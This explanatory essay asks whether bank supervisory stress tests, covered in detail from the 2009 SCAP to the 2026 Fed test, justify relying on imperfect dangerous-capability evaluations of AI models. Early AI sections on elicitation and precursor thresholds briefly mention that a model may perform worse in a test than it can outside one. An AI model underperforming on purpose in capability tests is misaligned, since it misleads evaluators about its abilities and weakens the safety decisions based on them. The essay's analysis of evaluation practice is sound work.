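# Bank stress tests as a precedent for relying on imperfect AI capability tests

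## How bank stress tests and AI capability tests work, and the argument that links them

In a supervisory stress test, a bank supervisor estimates how much capital a bank would have left after a hypothetical downturn. The United States ran its first big one in 2009, during the financial crisis, and large banks there and in Europe now go through one every year or two. An AI capability test (in full, a "dangerous capability evaluation") checks whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack. AI companies run these tests on their new models, sometimes with outside evaluators, and use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs and whether to release it.

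Bank stress tests and AI capability tests both have well-known faults. Stress test results depend on the tester's modelling choices, banks have found ways to look better when tested, and some banks have failed soon after passing. AI capability tests have comparable problems. For example, a model may perform worse in a test than it could outside one. Bank supervisors still rely on stress tests, and usually defend them by saying that they made banks hold more capital and manage their risks better. If this defense is sound, it might also justify a government or company relying on imperfect AI capability tests. How far it applies to AI depends on what each test measures and what happens after a bad result.

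### Bank capital and the American stress test

A bank funds its loans and investments mostly with borrowed money, mainly customers' deposits, and partly with shareholders' money, which is called its capital, or equity. The bank lends or invests this capital like the rest of its money, so "holding capital" doesn't mean keeping cash in a vault. When borrowers default, shareholders take the loss first, and depositors are in danger only once the capital has run out.

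Supervisors compare a bank's capital with the riskiness of its assets. They multiply the value of each asset by a risk weight. Under the American rules, the weight is 0% for a US Treasury bond, 50% for a typical home mortgage and 100% for an ordinary business loan. The sum is the bank's risk-weighted assets. The capital ratio is the bank's common equity (ordinary shares and retained profits, which regulators call common equity tier 1 or CET1) divided by its risk-weighted assets. A bank with $12bn of common equity and $100bn of risk-weighted assets has a capital ratio of 12%.

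The Federal Reserve, the US central bank and supervisor of the largest American banks, begins the American test by writing a scenario, a hypothetical path of unemployment, prices, interest rates and markets. The 2026 scenario, described in the Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test* (2026), assumed a severe global recession with heavy stress in property and corporate debt. In it, unemployment rose by 5.5 percentage points to 10%, and house prices fell by 30%, commercial property prices by 39% and share prices by 58%.

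The banks then supply data on their finances and risks, and the Fed feeds the data and the scenario into its own models. These project each bank's losses, revenues and expenses for each of the next nine quarters. Revenue can offset much of the losses, because a bank in a recession still collects interest from the borrowers who keep paying. In 2026 the Fed projected nearly $708bn of losses at 32 banks, but it projected that their combined capital ratio would fall by only 1.6 points, from 12.8% to 11.2%, before recovering to 12.7% by the end. The lowest ratio is the one that counts, because a bank that runs out of capital partway through would fail before it could recover.

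All 32 banks stayed above the legal minimum of 4.5%. The test's main use is now to help set each bank's capital requirement, rather than to show whether the bank passes. This began when the Federal Reserve's *Regulations Q, Y, and YY* (2020) created the stress capital buffer, which is extra capital on top of the minimum. The buffer equals the fall in the capital ratio under the scenario plus four quarters of planned dividends, with a floor of 2.5%.

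Suppose the bank with $12bn of equity loses $4bn in the scenario, after counting the income it still earns, and its risk-weighted assets stay at $100bn. It also plans to pay $0.5bn in dividends, or 0.5% of risk-weighted assets.

- Lowest projected ratio: (12 − 4) ÷ 100 = 8%, comfortably above the 4.5% minimum.
- Stress capital buffer: (12% − 8%) + 0.5% = 4.5%.
- Total requirement: 4.5% + 4.5% = 9%.

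If the bank enters the slump at 9%, loses 4 points and pays out half a point, it ends at 4.5%, exactly the minimum. It has 12% today, so it has $3bn to spare and may return that money to its shareholders. If its ratio falls below 9%, the bank can stay open, but the rules begin to limit its dividends, share buybacks and bonuses. Before 2020 the rules on payouts were stricter. The Federal Reserve assumed that a bank would keep making all its planned dividends and buybacks under stress, and required it to fund nine quarters of them in advance.

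Capital One and Citizens have the same numbers as the invented bank, a buffer of 4.5% and a total requirement of 9%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026). The American arm of Deutsche Bank has a buffer of 11.5% and must hold 16%. The very largest banks also have a surcharge for their importance to the financial system, so JPMorgan Chase must hold 11.5% although its buffer is only 2.5%. Of the 31 banks on the list whose buffer comes from a test, 12, including JPMorgan, have the minimum buffer of 2.5%. A flat rule required the same 2.5% of every bank before the stress capital buffer existed, so the test currently adds nothing to the capital those 12 must hold.

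For the others, the Fed's modelling directly affects the capital requirement. If its models put the invented bank's loss at $3bn instead of $4bn, the bank's requirement drops to 8% and it can pay out another $1bn, though nothing about the bank has changed. This is an example of model dependence, the degree to which a test result reflects the tester's modelling choices rather than the thing tested. The Fed acknowledges this problem. In 2025 the banks' combined ratio fell by 1.8 points, less than in recent years, and the Fed attributed this partly to unintended volatility in its models, according to regreport.info's *Fed's 2025 stress test shows banks well positioned to withstand severe recession* (2025). The effects of the choice of scenario are just as hard to interpret. In the 2026 scenario, interest rates fell less than in the previous year's. That lowered projected capital by shrinking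 banks' gains on their bonds, but also raised it by increasing the interest they would earn.

The Fed has responded by changing the last step. In February 2026 its board froze every bank's buffer until 2027 so that the public could first comment on the models. The 2026 test therefore still used a scenario and models to project each bank's lowest ratio, but it did not affect required capital. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) explains that from 2028 the Fed will set each bank's buffer from the average of its two latest tests. If the invented bank's projected fall were 4 points one year and 2 points the next, the old formula would cut its requirement from 9% to 7%. With averaging, the requirement in the second year would be 8%. Averaging makes the requirement change less, but the models may be as inaccurate as before.

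### Whose model does the calculation

In the American test, the supervisor produces the results using its own models. Banks also test themselves with their own models. In the EU-wide stress test, which relies mainly on this method, each bank projects its losses under a common scenario and common rules, and supervisors check and challenge what it submits.

A supervisor's model treats every bank alike and gives banks no say in the result. However, it captures less about a bank's borrowers than the bank itself knows, and a mistake in it affects every bank at once. A bank's model may fit its business better, but the bank has good reason to favour optimistic results. Til Schuermann, writing for the Systemic Risk Centre (2026), a research centre in London, recommends that supervisors and banks each build their own models and run both tests at the same time. If the results differ widely, the supervisor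 at least knows where to start asking questions.

Stress tests that banks run themselves also give separate insight into the quality of a bank's risk management, as Kathryn Judge notes in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a case study she wrote for Microsoft. A supervisor who sees that a bank cannot add up its own exposures has learned something important, whatever ratio the test produces.

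### The steps of an AI capability test

An AI capability test starts from a threat. Evaluators ask who might use the model to do what harm, such as a criminal of modest skill who wants to break into a company's network. They cannot let the model attack a real company, so they build a task that stands in for the threat, perhaps a simulated network with a few dozen machines. They then use prompting, tools and further training to bring out the best performance the model is capable of, a step called elicitation. They may also test a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. The score is often the share of attempts that succeed. Evaluators compare it with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Someone must then decide whether to release the model, restrict it, protect it better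 or stop.

Suppose a developer's policy requires more safeguards before release if a model takes over the simulated network in at least half of its attempts. The model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts with plain prompts and 6 of 10 with better tools. The evaluators report the higher figure, so the developer must add safeguards. If the evaluators had stopped at plain prompts, the same model would have passed. Elicitation therefore plays roughly the same role in this test as the loss models do in the Fed's, because changing either one changes the result even when the model or bank being tested stays the same.

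Errors in AI capability tests are more one-sided than in banking, though. The Fed's models can make a bank look either weaker or stronger than it is. When an AI model completes a task, evaluators know it can do at least that much, but when it fails, they have much weaker evidence that it can't. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, describes such results as lower bounds on a model's abilities. The paper adds that even a solid score holds only for tasks like those in the test. If a model answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a standard set, it can be expected to answer about 60% of other questions from that set. The same success rate can't be assumed against real targets, because they don't come from the set.

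Some developers try to allow for this by testing for a precursor, a lesser ability that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. The gap between the two is meant to give them time to act. Barnett and Thiergart report that early versions of the safety policies at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two leading AI developers, explicitly discuss this gap, which is sometimes called a "safety buffer". Unlike the stress capital buffer, which is money a bank already has when losses occur, the safety buffer is only an expectation about the order in which abilities will appear. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nothing guarantees this order, so a precursor and the dangerous ability could appear together.

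Bank stress tests also measure a shortfall in the same unit as its remedy. A bank that falls one percentage point short of its requirement can fix the problem by adding one percentage point of capital. An AI capability test counts completed tasks, but the remedies are measures such as filters on the model's answers, closer monitoring of users, tighter security around the model or a smaller group of customers. No formula converts 6 successes out of 10 into a quantity of monitoring, so someone, usually an employee of the developer, has to judge how much is enough.

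AI developers usually test their own models with their own tools and invite outsiders to take part on agreed terms. This is closer to the stress tests that banks run on themselves than to the ones the Federal Reserve runs.

### The argument from precedent

Put as a series of steps, the argument from bank stress tests to AI capability tests runs like this:

1. The stress test is flawed, and the supervisors who use it know that.
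2. Even so, supervisors learn from it, and banks behave more carefully because of it.
3. Doing without it would be worse.
4. So supervisors should rely on the test while improving it.
5. AI capability tests are like stress tests in the ways that make steps 2 and 3 true.
6. So developers and governments should rely on AI capability tests while improving them.

The first step needs little defense after the Fed's own remarks about its models. The second has support from Greg Feldberg (2024), who covered several of the banks in the 2009 test as a Federal Reserve analyst and told Congress that the test was a revolution in supervision. Before it, supervisors mostly analyzed a bank's balance sheet and risk management as they stood on a given date; afterwards they also looked ahead. The American Action Forum's *The Evolution of Bank Stress Testing and the Significance of Opening Scenarios* describes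 two separate ways the tests discipline banks. The buffer turns a projected weakness into a binding requirement. Preparing for a severe scenario may also help a bank find weaknesses that its daily risk management overlooks, even if its own models disagree with the supervisor's.

The capital mechanism can work even when the scenario is wrong. Equity that a bank holds because of a hypothetical property crash will absorb a loss from fraud or a trading blunder just as well. This is probably the best reason to think that a flawed stress test can still do good. It is not obvious that AI safeguards work the same way, since a filter that blocks requests for help with hacking does nothing about biological weapons.

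The third step, that doing without the test would be worse, depends on what the test is compared with. Nobody proposes to abolish capital requirements, so the realistic alternative to a stress capital buffer is a flat buffer like the earlier one. Compared with that, the American design is hard to fault on safety grounds, because its 2.5% floor keeps the requirement at the flat rule's level even when the test result is far too generous. A test without such a floor is more dangerous. If a pass allows a bank to run down its capital, or a developer to drop a safeguard it would otherwise have kept, then a false pass (a pass for a bank or model that is in fact unsafe) can leave everyone worse off than no test. Whether an AI test is better than none therefore depends on what a developer has to do for a model that passes.

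*How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, a forum post on whether weak rules are better than none, defends a modest form of the third step. It argues that mandatory safety testing has a small chance of catching a catastrophic problem, and that weak regulation in general would probably do little about misaligned AI. That small chance may justify running the tests, but it gives little reason to trust a passing result.

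Much of the disagreement is about what "rely" means. In the weak sense, a supervisor relies on a test by treating it as one piece of evidence among several. Feldberg takes this view of stress tests. He places them within a wider set of supervisory tools and wants them run with several scenarios instead of one. In the strong sense, the test result alone determines how much capital a bank must hold or whether a model can be released. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official at the think tank Better Markets, objects to strong reliance even in banking. According to 鲍's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, Appel wants the Fed to stop basing capital requirements on an increasingly hollow exercise and to use the test as a flexible way to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

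Barnett and Thiergart reach a similar conclusion about AI tests. They accept that capability tests are valuable for basic science and as shared reference points for regulatory decisions, but they don't think the tests should be the main way of ensuring that AI systems are safe. They argue that a test can mark the latest point at which someone must act, and that waiting until then may mean acting too late. They therefore accept much of the second step but still reject the conclusion in its strong sense. A defender of the precedent would have to show that the banks' experience supports strong reliance on tests, and not only the weak reliance that almost nobody disputes.

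### Who has compared the two fields

Few authors make the whole argument. The most direct comparison comes from Microsoft, which in December 2024 gathered experts from eight fields, including aviation, medicines, nuclear energy and finance, to see what AI testing could learn from them. Judge, who wrote the case study on banks, calls stress testing one of the most important regulatory innovations to come out of the 2008 crisis. But she says its benefits depend on the circumstances in which supervisors run the tests, and that much of the first round's rigor came from the rescue money that backed it.

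Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* (June 2025) groups bank stress testing with cybersecurity, as fields where the thing being tested interacts with a changing environment and testers mostly seek insight about risk. It puts aviation and medicines in a stricter group, where a product must pass before anyone may sell it. The description of stress testing fits what Appel wants better than it fits the American test since 2020, whose result feeds directly into a legal requirement. Microsoft also develops AI, so it has an interest in which group regulators choose for AI. The paper says that no analogy fits AI perfectly, and it finds genome editing and nanoscience more instructive than banking because their risks, like AI's, depend heavily on the particular use.

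Nathan Barnard's 2023 case study for the Effective Altruism Forum goes further into banking history. Barnard concludes that an AI regulator should resemble a central bank, with technical staff and independence from the government of the day. He also found no race to the bottom, since countries adopted strict stress tests even though banks do move business to wherever the rules are lighter. In a podcast interview, he said that he did not want to overstate the analogy, and that most of the value lay in seeing how complex regulation works. He also conceded that good financial rules have tended to come after a crisis, which is a problem if the first AI disaster is a very large one.

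Barnard advised AI evaluators to keep the details of their tests secret, as he said the Federal Reserve did by disclosing neither its models nor its scenarios to banks. The Fed did guard its models, but it has long published the scenario before each test. It has since become more open. Kyle Campbell's *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026) reports that the Fed's board voted 6-1 on 30 September 2026 to seek public comment on scenarios and models every year. Secrecy may still be right for AI tests, but the American precedent no longer supports it.

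*Stress Testing Governance*, a 2022 article in the Vanderbilt Law Review, comes closest to a general version of the argument, though it is not about AI. It examines stress tests across government and finds them powerful but badly flawed, with too little transparency, oversight and imagination. Its examples are a reason not to accept the argument's second step too easily. American agencies rehearsed a pandemic spreading from China the year before COVID-19, and a hurricane striking New Orleans months before Katrina. The article finds that such exercises too often did little to improve readiness for the crisis that followed.

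## The 2009 American test that helped end a panic

The best evidence that an imperfect stress test can do good comes from the first big American one, the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program (SCAP) of 2009. Supervisors ran it in about ten weeks, during a banking panic, and said openly that its estimates were uncertain. American banks sold $0.2bn of new common shares in the first quarter of that year and $63bn in the second, when the results came out.

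### Why investors could not judge the banks

By early 2009 Congress had created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), a $700bn rescue fund, and the Treasury had used it to put capital into nearly 700 lenders, but bank shares kept falling. According to *Bank Capital, Phase 2* (Clark, Kabaker and Sachs, 2018), an account by three officials who worked on the rescue, the International Monetary Fund and some private analysts thought American financial institutions might lose up to $2tn. TARP had only $250bn to $300bn left.

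Investors feared large losses but had little idea how large. Michael Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, recalls from his time at the Treasury that many large banks could not credibly answer questions about their exposure to mortgages, so investors assumed the worst. Suppose a bank has $10bn of equity and its coming losses could be anything from $2bn to $15bn. Its shares may be a bargain if it loses $2bn, but they are worthless if it loses $15bn. Few people will buy new shares with that much uncertainty, so the bank can't raise the capital that would make it safe.

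The Treasury's earlier help had not solved this problem, partly because the Treasury had bought preferred shares, which pay a set dividend and rank ahead of common shares. The dividend would rise after five years, and Clark and colleagues write that investors began to see the money as a loan the banks would have to repay. Rumors that the new Obama administration might nationalize some banks put further pressure on their shares.

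### How supervisors set the scenario and challenged the banks

On 10 February 2009 the Treasury announced that supervisors would test the largest American banking companies. The test covered all 19 with more than $100bn of assets, which together held two-thirds of the US banking system's assets. Supervisors wrote two scenarios. The baseline followed private forecasts and market prices. The "more adverse" scenario assumed a deeper recession and determined how much capital banks needed.

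| | Baseline | More adverse |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth, 2009 | −2.0% | −3.3% |
| Economic growth, 2010 | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Average unemployment, 2009 | 8.4% | 8.9% |
| Average unemployment, 2010 | 8.8% | 10.3% |
| House prices, 2009 | −14% | −22% |
| House prices, 2010 | −4% | −7% |

The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), a paper on the test's method, explains how supervisors judged the severity of the adverse scenario, which they did not intend as a worst case. Based on the errors in private forecasts since the late 1970s, they estimated a roughly 10% chance that unemployment in 2010 would be at least as high as in the scenario. By the time the Fed published the paper on 24 April, forecasters already expected unemployment of 9.3% in 2010, and many observers thought the scenario was too mild.

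The loss estimates were much harsher than the scenario. Supervisors projected that the 19 companies would lose 9.1% of their loans in two years, a higher rate than American banks suffered in the worst years of the 1930s. Some banks told Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), that these loss rates implied a worse economy than the one in the scenario. Nearly all agreed that the loss rates were a better measure of the test's strictness than the scenario was, according to the GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010).

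Unlike today's American test, the SCAP started from the banks' own estimates. Supervisors gave each bank a range of loss rates for 12 kinds of loan, such as 18% to 20% over two years for credit cards, and asked for strong evidence from any bank that wanted to use a lower rate. More than 150 examiners, economists and analysts then reviewed the submissions. In *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, a speech he gave as Fed chairman, Ben Bernanke (2009) describes how they looked for missing information and optimistic assumptions, questioned managers and changed figures they disagreed with. They also ran their own models on mortgage data that every bank had to supply in the same form. Comparing 19 banks at once helped them notice when a bank expected unusually small losses on a particular kind of loan.

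Supervisors chose the stricter option on several disputed points. They generally gave banks no credit for future cost cuts, although some bankers said banks would certainly cut costs in such a recession. In April 2009 a new accounting rule softened the treatment of securities whose market price had fallen. Some staff wanted to apply the rule throughout the test, but supervisors left it out of the adverse scenario.

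To pass, a bank had to finish 2010 with common equity of at least 4% of its risk-weighted assets, after two years of the adverse scenario. Its Tier 1 capital, a broader measure that also counts some preferred shares, had to be at least 6%.

### The results, bank by bank

Supervisors normally keep their findings about a bank confidential. This time the Fed published each company's projected losses by type of loan, its resources for absorbing them and its shortfall, because it believed openness would reduce uncertainty. An industry total would have helped much less, because an investor who knew only that the 19 companies were a combined $75bn short would still have had to guess which ones needed capital.

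The detail also let outsiders compare the Fed's estimates with their own. Bernanke cited two recent studies. The International Monetary Fund's figures implied that banks would lose about 8% of their loans under stress, and a rating agency expected about 4.75% a year, or 9.5% over two years. The Fed's 9.1% lay between them. Some bankers still complained to the GAO that the Fed had not fully explained how it derived its loss figures from its assumptions.

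The Federal Reserve published the results on 7 May, in a second paper with the same title. In the adverse scenario, the 19 companies would lose about $600bn and have $363bn of revenue and reserves to absorb the losses. Nine had enough capital. The other ten had been $185bn short at the end of 2008, almost entirely in common equity. By May, asset sales, share exchanges and better earnings than the scenario assumed had cut the shortfall to $75bn, and the ten had until 9 November to close it.

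| Company | Gap at end of 2008 ($bn) | Still to raise in May 2009 ($bn) | Raised by 9 November ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 46.5 | 33.9 | 35.9 |
| Wells Fargo | 17.3 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| GMAC | 6.7 | 11.5 | 4.6 |
| Citigroup | 92.6 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Regions | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| SunTrust | 3.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| KeyCorp | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Morgan Stanley | 8.3 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Fifth Third | 2.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
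| PNC | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Total | 185.0 | 74.6 | 76.6 |

Nine of the ten met the deadline, and the GAO counts all nine as having raised the capital privately. That is a generous description of Citigroup, which closed its remaining gap entirely by converting preferred shares into common ones. A conversion brings in no new cash, but it gives the bank more of the capital that absorbs losses first. The totals for all 19 companies show the same shift toward common equity, which rose by half during 2009, from $412bn to $622bn, while Tier 1 capital rose only from $837bn to $846bn. Some of the new common equity replaced preferred shares that banks bought back from the Treasury.

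The exception was GMAC, a car-loan company tied to the failing American car industry. Supervisors lowered its requirement, and in December the Treasury used a TARP program for carmakers to supply the last $3.8bn.

### What happened in the markets

Announcing the test did not calm investors. One measure of their fear is the price of a credit default swap, a contract that insures a lender against a borrower's default. According to the GAO, the average annual cost of insuring the debt of 12 of the 19 companies rose from 3.3% of the insured amount at the start of February 2009 to 6.1% at the start of March. Some people the GAO interviewed thought that announcing the test almost three months before its results may have added to the uncertainty.

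The cost then fell to 4.2% at the start of May and 2.5% at the start of June. Shares in the listed companies rose by nearly 80% between the start of March and the start of June, while the broad American market rose by about a third. So banks recovered more strongly than other companies, but about half of the fall in insurance costs came before the Fed published any results.

Event studies try to isolate the effect of a single piece of news on a share's price. Researchers estimate how the price would have moved without the news, usually from the movement of the market, and attribute any difference to the news. Morgan, Peristiani and Savino applied this method to the SCAP in *The information value of the stress test and bank opacity*. They looked at four dates: the announcement of the test, the Treasury's publication in late February of its terms for supplying capital, the method paper in April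 and the results in May. Around the time the Treasury published its terms, Bernanke told Congress that the government would not use the results as a basis for nationalizing banks.

*Stress Test Success and Bank Opacity* (Morgan, 2011) finds that two of these events clearly lifted the shares of the ten companies with capital gaps relative to the other nine: the late-February news about the Treasury's terms and nationalization, and the release of the results. The gain after the results surprised the researchers, who had expected a public shortfall to be bad news. Investors had already worked out which banks were weak, since the two groups' shares had diverged well before the test. But they had not known the size of the gaps, which may have been smaller than they feared. To check this, the researchers used each bank's share movement in late February as a sign of how large a gap investors expected.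 Among banks with similar expected gaps, those with larger announced gaps did worse.

This is good evidence that the results contained new information, although it depends on an indirect measure of what investors expected. Heitz and Wheeler note that event studies of other American and European stress tests have had mixed results. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner point out that a standard event study can miss information, because large reactions in opposite directions can look like a small one.

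### The Treasury's money and the test

Supervisors could publish bad news because the Treasury had promised capital to banks that needed it. Under its Capital Assistance Program, any of the 19 companies that could not raise enough money privately could sell preferred shares to the Treasury, which would convert into common equity when needed. Judge notes that supervisors are reluctant to run a public exercise that might reveal bad news unless they can contain the damage. Without rescue money, a supervisor who finds a large bank short of capital has to choose between publishing the finding, which may start a run, and softening it, which leaves the bank weak.

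The promise was limited by what the Treasury had left in TARP. In late 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had privately projected a capital shortfall of up to $290bn in a stress scenario and $684bn in an extreme one. The remaining funds could not have covered the larger figure, so supervisors had a reason to avoid finding a gap that big, though there is no direct evidence that this influenced them. Clark and colleagues describe the earlier projections as rough estimates that did not fully count banks' earnings, and the SCAP's loss rates were severe by historical standards.

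Perhaps the money alone calmed the panic, and the test was mostly a way of presenting the money. The late-February news supports this view, because it lifted the weaker banks' shares more than two months before any results came out and was entirely about how the government would treat a bank that fell short. Other public support, such as the guarantees on bank debt and the Fed's emergency lending, probably helped too.

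However, public money alone had already failed to end the panic. 18 of the 19 companies had taken nearly $190bn in total from TARP, which had existed since the previous autumn. Feldberg and Andrew Metrick pointed out in 2019 that the Treasury had given that capital to banks that passed a traditional check of their health on a given date, and investors remained nervous. The Capital Assistance Program, which funded the new promise, closed in November 2009 without making any investments. And if only the promise had mattered, the size of each bank's announced gap should not have affected its share price.

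The test and the money most likely worked together. Investors learned from the test how much capital each bank needed, and the Treasury's promise assured them that the bank would get it. The 2009 case therefore supports relying on a flawed test when a remedy is ready before the results arrive, but it can't show that the test would have worked without one. Europe's later tests, which had no common backstop, are better evidence on that question. For AI, the equivalent of the Treasury's money would be a safeguard that a developer can apply as soon as a test finds a dangerous ability.

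### Whether the loss estimates were accurate

The recovery depended on investors finding the loss estimates believable, not on the estimates being right. Bernanke said that "any loss forecast is inherently uncertain", and the Fed described its figures as answers to a "what if" question.

The companies' actual loan losses in 2009 were $141bn, well below the GAO's benchmark of $229bn, which was half of the two-year estimate. But the adverse scenario did not happen, so the gap doesn't prove that the models were too harsh. Unemployment did reach 10% at the end of 2009, slightly above the assumed path, but house prices fell by only about 2% that year instead of more than 20%, and the economy was growing again by the third quarter. Losses on ordinary mortgages were 62% below the benchmark. Credit card losses, which depend more on unemployment, came closest, at 23% below. We would expect this pattern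 if the models were roughly right, but a single year in an economy different from the scenario is weak evidence.

The test may also have helped prevent the recession it assumed. The Fed hoped that stronger banks would keep lending and make a deeper slump less likely. To the extent that this worked, it removed the chance to check how accurate the estimates were.

The test could also underestimate losses at individual banks. In 2009 alone, GMAC lost more on some kinds of loans than supervisors had projected for two years of the adverse scenario.

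## The Federal Reserve's annual reviews and the evidence that they changed banks

The SCAP was a single emergency exercise. In 2011 the Federal Reserve made stress testing routine with the Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review (CCAR), an annual review of large banks' capital plans. The panic was over by then, so the case for CCAR rests on the usual defense that the tests improved banks' capital and risk management. There is fair evidence for both improvements, and some of the best of it suggests that the supervisors' questions mattered more than the test results.

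### How the annual review worked

Each year a bank sent the Fed a capital plan, which listed the dividends, share buybacks and share sales it intended to make over nine quarters. The Fed reviewed the plan in two parts.

In the quantitative part, the Fed ran a stress test using its own models. A bank had to keep its capital ratio (then the "tier 1 common ratio", an older version of today's measure) at 5% or more throughout the scenario while making every payout in its plan. The invented bank from earlier has $12bn of equity and $100bn of risk-weighted assets, and loses $4bn in the scenario. It passes if it plans to pay out $2.5bn over the nine quarters, which takes its ratio down to 5.5%, but fails if it plans to pay out $3.5bn, which takes the ratio down to 4.5%. From 2013 the Fed showed banks its preliminary estimates and gave them one chance to reduce their payouts, so the bank with the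 larger plan could still pass by cutting its payouts by $0.5bn.

In the qualitative part, the Fed examined how the bank had arrived at its plan. Examiners judged whether the bank's own stress tests covered the risks of all its activities, whether the assumptions were reasonable, and whether its board and internal controls were likely to catch mistakes. The Federal Reserve's *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2014* (2014) explains that a standard test can't fully capture the risks specific to one bank, so a bank could pass the quantitative part and still fail the review.

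If a bank failed either part, the Fed could object to its plan, and the bank then needed written permission for any payout. In practice the Fed usually let the bank keep paying what it had paid the year before and blocked only the increase. Blocking the increase kept some capital in the bank and gave shareholders a reason to be angry with the managers.

### The 2014 refusals

In 2014 the Fed reviewed the capital plans of 30 banks, which held about 80% of the assets of all American bank holding companies. It approved 25 plans and refused five. The lowest capital ratios it projected for some of these banks show that most of the refusals had little to do with the ratios.

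| Bank | Lowest projected ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| RBS Citizens | 9.0% | Refused on qualitative grounds |
| Santander's American arm | 7.9% | Refused on qualitative grounds |
| HSBC's American arm | 6.6% | Refused on qualitative grounds |
| Citigroup | 6.5% | Refused on qualitative grounds |
| Goldman Sachs | 5.7%, then 6.1% after cutting payouts | Approved |
| JPMorgan Chase | 5.5% | Approved |
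| Bank of America | 5.0%, then 5.3% after cutting payouts | Approved |
| Zions | 4.4% | Refused for falling below 5% |

Citigroup had a higher projected ratio than JPMorgan Chase, but the Fed doubted that Citigroup understood its own risks. The bank could not adequately project its revenue and losses under stress for important parts of its global business, and its internal scenarios did not cover all of its activities. According to the Federal Reserve, no single fault justified a refusal, but together they made the planning process unreliable. Supervisors had already told Citigroup to fix some of these faults, and it had not done enough. This is some reason to think that the power to refuse a plan added something to ordinary supervision.

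The refusal blocked Citigroup's plan to buy back $6.4bn of its shares and raise its dividend, and its share price fell more than 5% in after-hours trading, according to City AM's *Fed blow to Citi as five banks fail stress tests*. The four banks that failed on qualitative grounds had until June to submit new plans. They asked for more time, and the Federal Reserve's *Deadline extension for capital plan resubmissions* (2014) gave them until January 2015. They could not increase payouts until the Fed approved the new plans.

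Citigroup passed the next review. Santander's American arm had received the same sanction but failed the qualitative part again in 2015 and 2016. However, Santander was new to the process in 2014 and had more to repair, as the Fed had found widespread faults in its governance, controls, data systems and risk management.

Banks failed the qualitative part of the reviews eight times in three years, according to *US Treasury stance on CCAR a return to ‘bad old days’*, a Risk.net report on a Treasury proposal to weaken the reviews. Critics warned that the proposal would take away much of supervisors' power to make banks improve their risk management.

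*Bank Stress Testing* (Schneider, Strahan and Yang, 2023) found that the large trading banks faced the toughest tests and failed more often than other banks, despite submitting more conservative plans. This is evidence against the common suspicion that the biggest banks could use their influence to get an easy test. The paper also found little evidence that political or regulatory connections affected the quantitative part of the tests.

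### How much of the new capital came from the tests

Large banks' capital ratios have risen from roughly 5% after the financial crisis to 12% or more, and Barr says the stress tests directly contributed. Most of the rise had happened by the end of 2013, when the ratio for the 30 banks in the 2014 review was 11.6%, up from 5.5% in the first quarter of 2009 (Federal Reserve, 2014). Their common equity grew by $511bn over that period, to $971bn. Dividing equity by the ratio gives risk-weighted assets of about $8.4tn at both dates, so the banks raised the ratio almost entirely by adding equity, not by shrinking or moving into assets with lower risk weights.

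The main rival explanation for this increase is Basel III, the international agreement on bank capital that followed the crisis. The Fed adopted its version in July 2013, and the new minimums began to take effect only in 2014, after nearly all of the increase, so banks were not adding capital to meet minimums already in force. But regulators had agreed on the outline of Basel III in 2010, and banks had good reason to prepare early.

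CCAR didn't cause all of the early increase either. The 19 companies in the SCAP added $210bn of common equity during 2009, two years before the first annual review. Early 2009 was also close to the worst point of the crisis, so some recovery was likely under any rules.

A comparison that starts before the crisis avoids the last problem. Til Schuermann, in his article for the Systemic Risk Centre, calculates that American banks had $486bn of common equity behind $10.1tn of assets at the end of 2006, and $2.1tn behind about $23.6tn at the end of 2024. Equity rose from 4.8% to 8.9% of total assets, a measure that doesn't depend on risk weights. Schuermann believes that stress testing contributed more to this increase in the United States than Basel III did. He helped to lead the New York Fed's response to the crisis, so he knows the subject well but is not a neutral judge, and the totals alone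 aren't enough to work out how much each contributed.

The banks' own complaints are perhaps better evidence. According to Barr, large banks complained that CCAR's unpredictability forced them to commit in advance to lower payouts and more capital than they otherwise would have, which is the effect supervisors wanted. Consistent with this complaint, the Federal Reserve expected in 2014 that the 30 banks together would distribute 40% less than they earned over the following year, and that 28 of them would build up capital.

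### What happened when supervisors asked more questions

More capital makes a bank safer if its assets stay the same. A bank may also respond to a test by taking less risk. To find out whether tested banks do this, researchers need to compare them with similar untested banks, which are hard to find because supervisors test the largest ones.

*The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny in the EU-wide stress test* (Kok, Müller and colleagues, 2021) compares how 63 banks that took the 2016 European test and 69 that did not changed between 2015 and 2017. The comparison removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general recovery. The paper's measure of risk, the average risk weight on a bank's loans and other credit exposures, fell by 4.2 percentage points more at the tested banks. Müller and Ongena give the tested banks' average before the test as 43.7%,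 so the extra fall was about a tenth of that. On €100bn of loans, it would reduce risk-weighted assets from €43.7bn to €39.5bn.

The researchers then looked for the cause. In the European test, the European Central Bank (ECB) compares banks' projections with those of its own models. Where the two differ materially, the ECB flags the difference, and the bank must change or justify its projection. This process lasts several months. Banks that received more than the median number of flags cut their average risk weight by 5.6 points more than the other tested banks. They had not been riskier beforehand, so the larger cut was not simply the result of supervisors flagging banks with more risk to cut.

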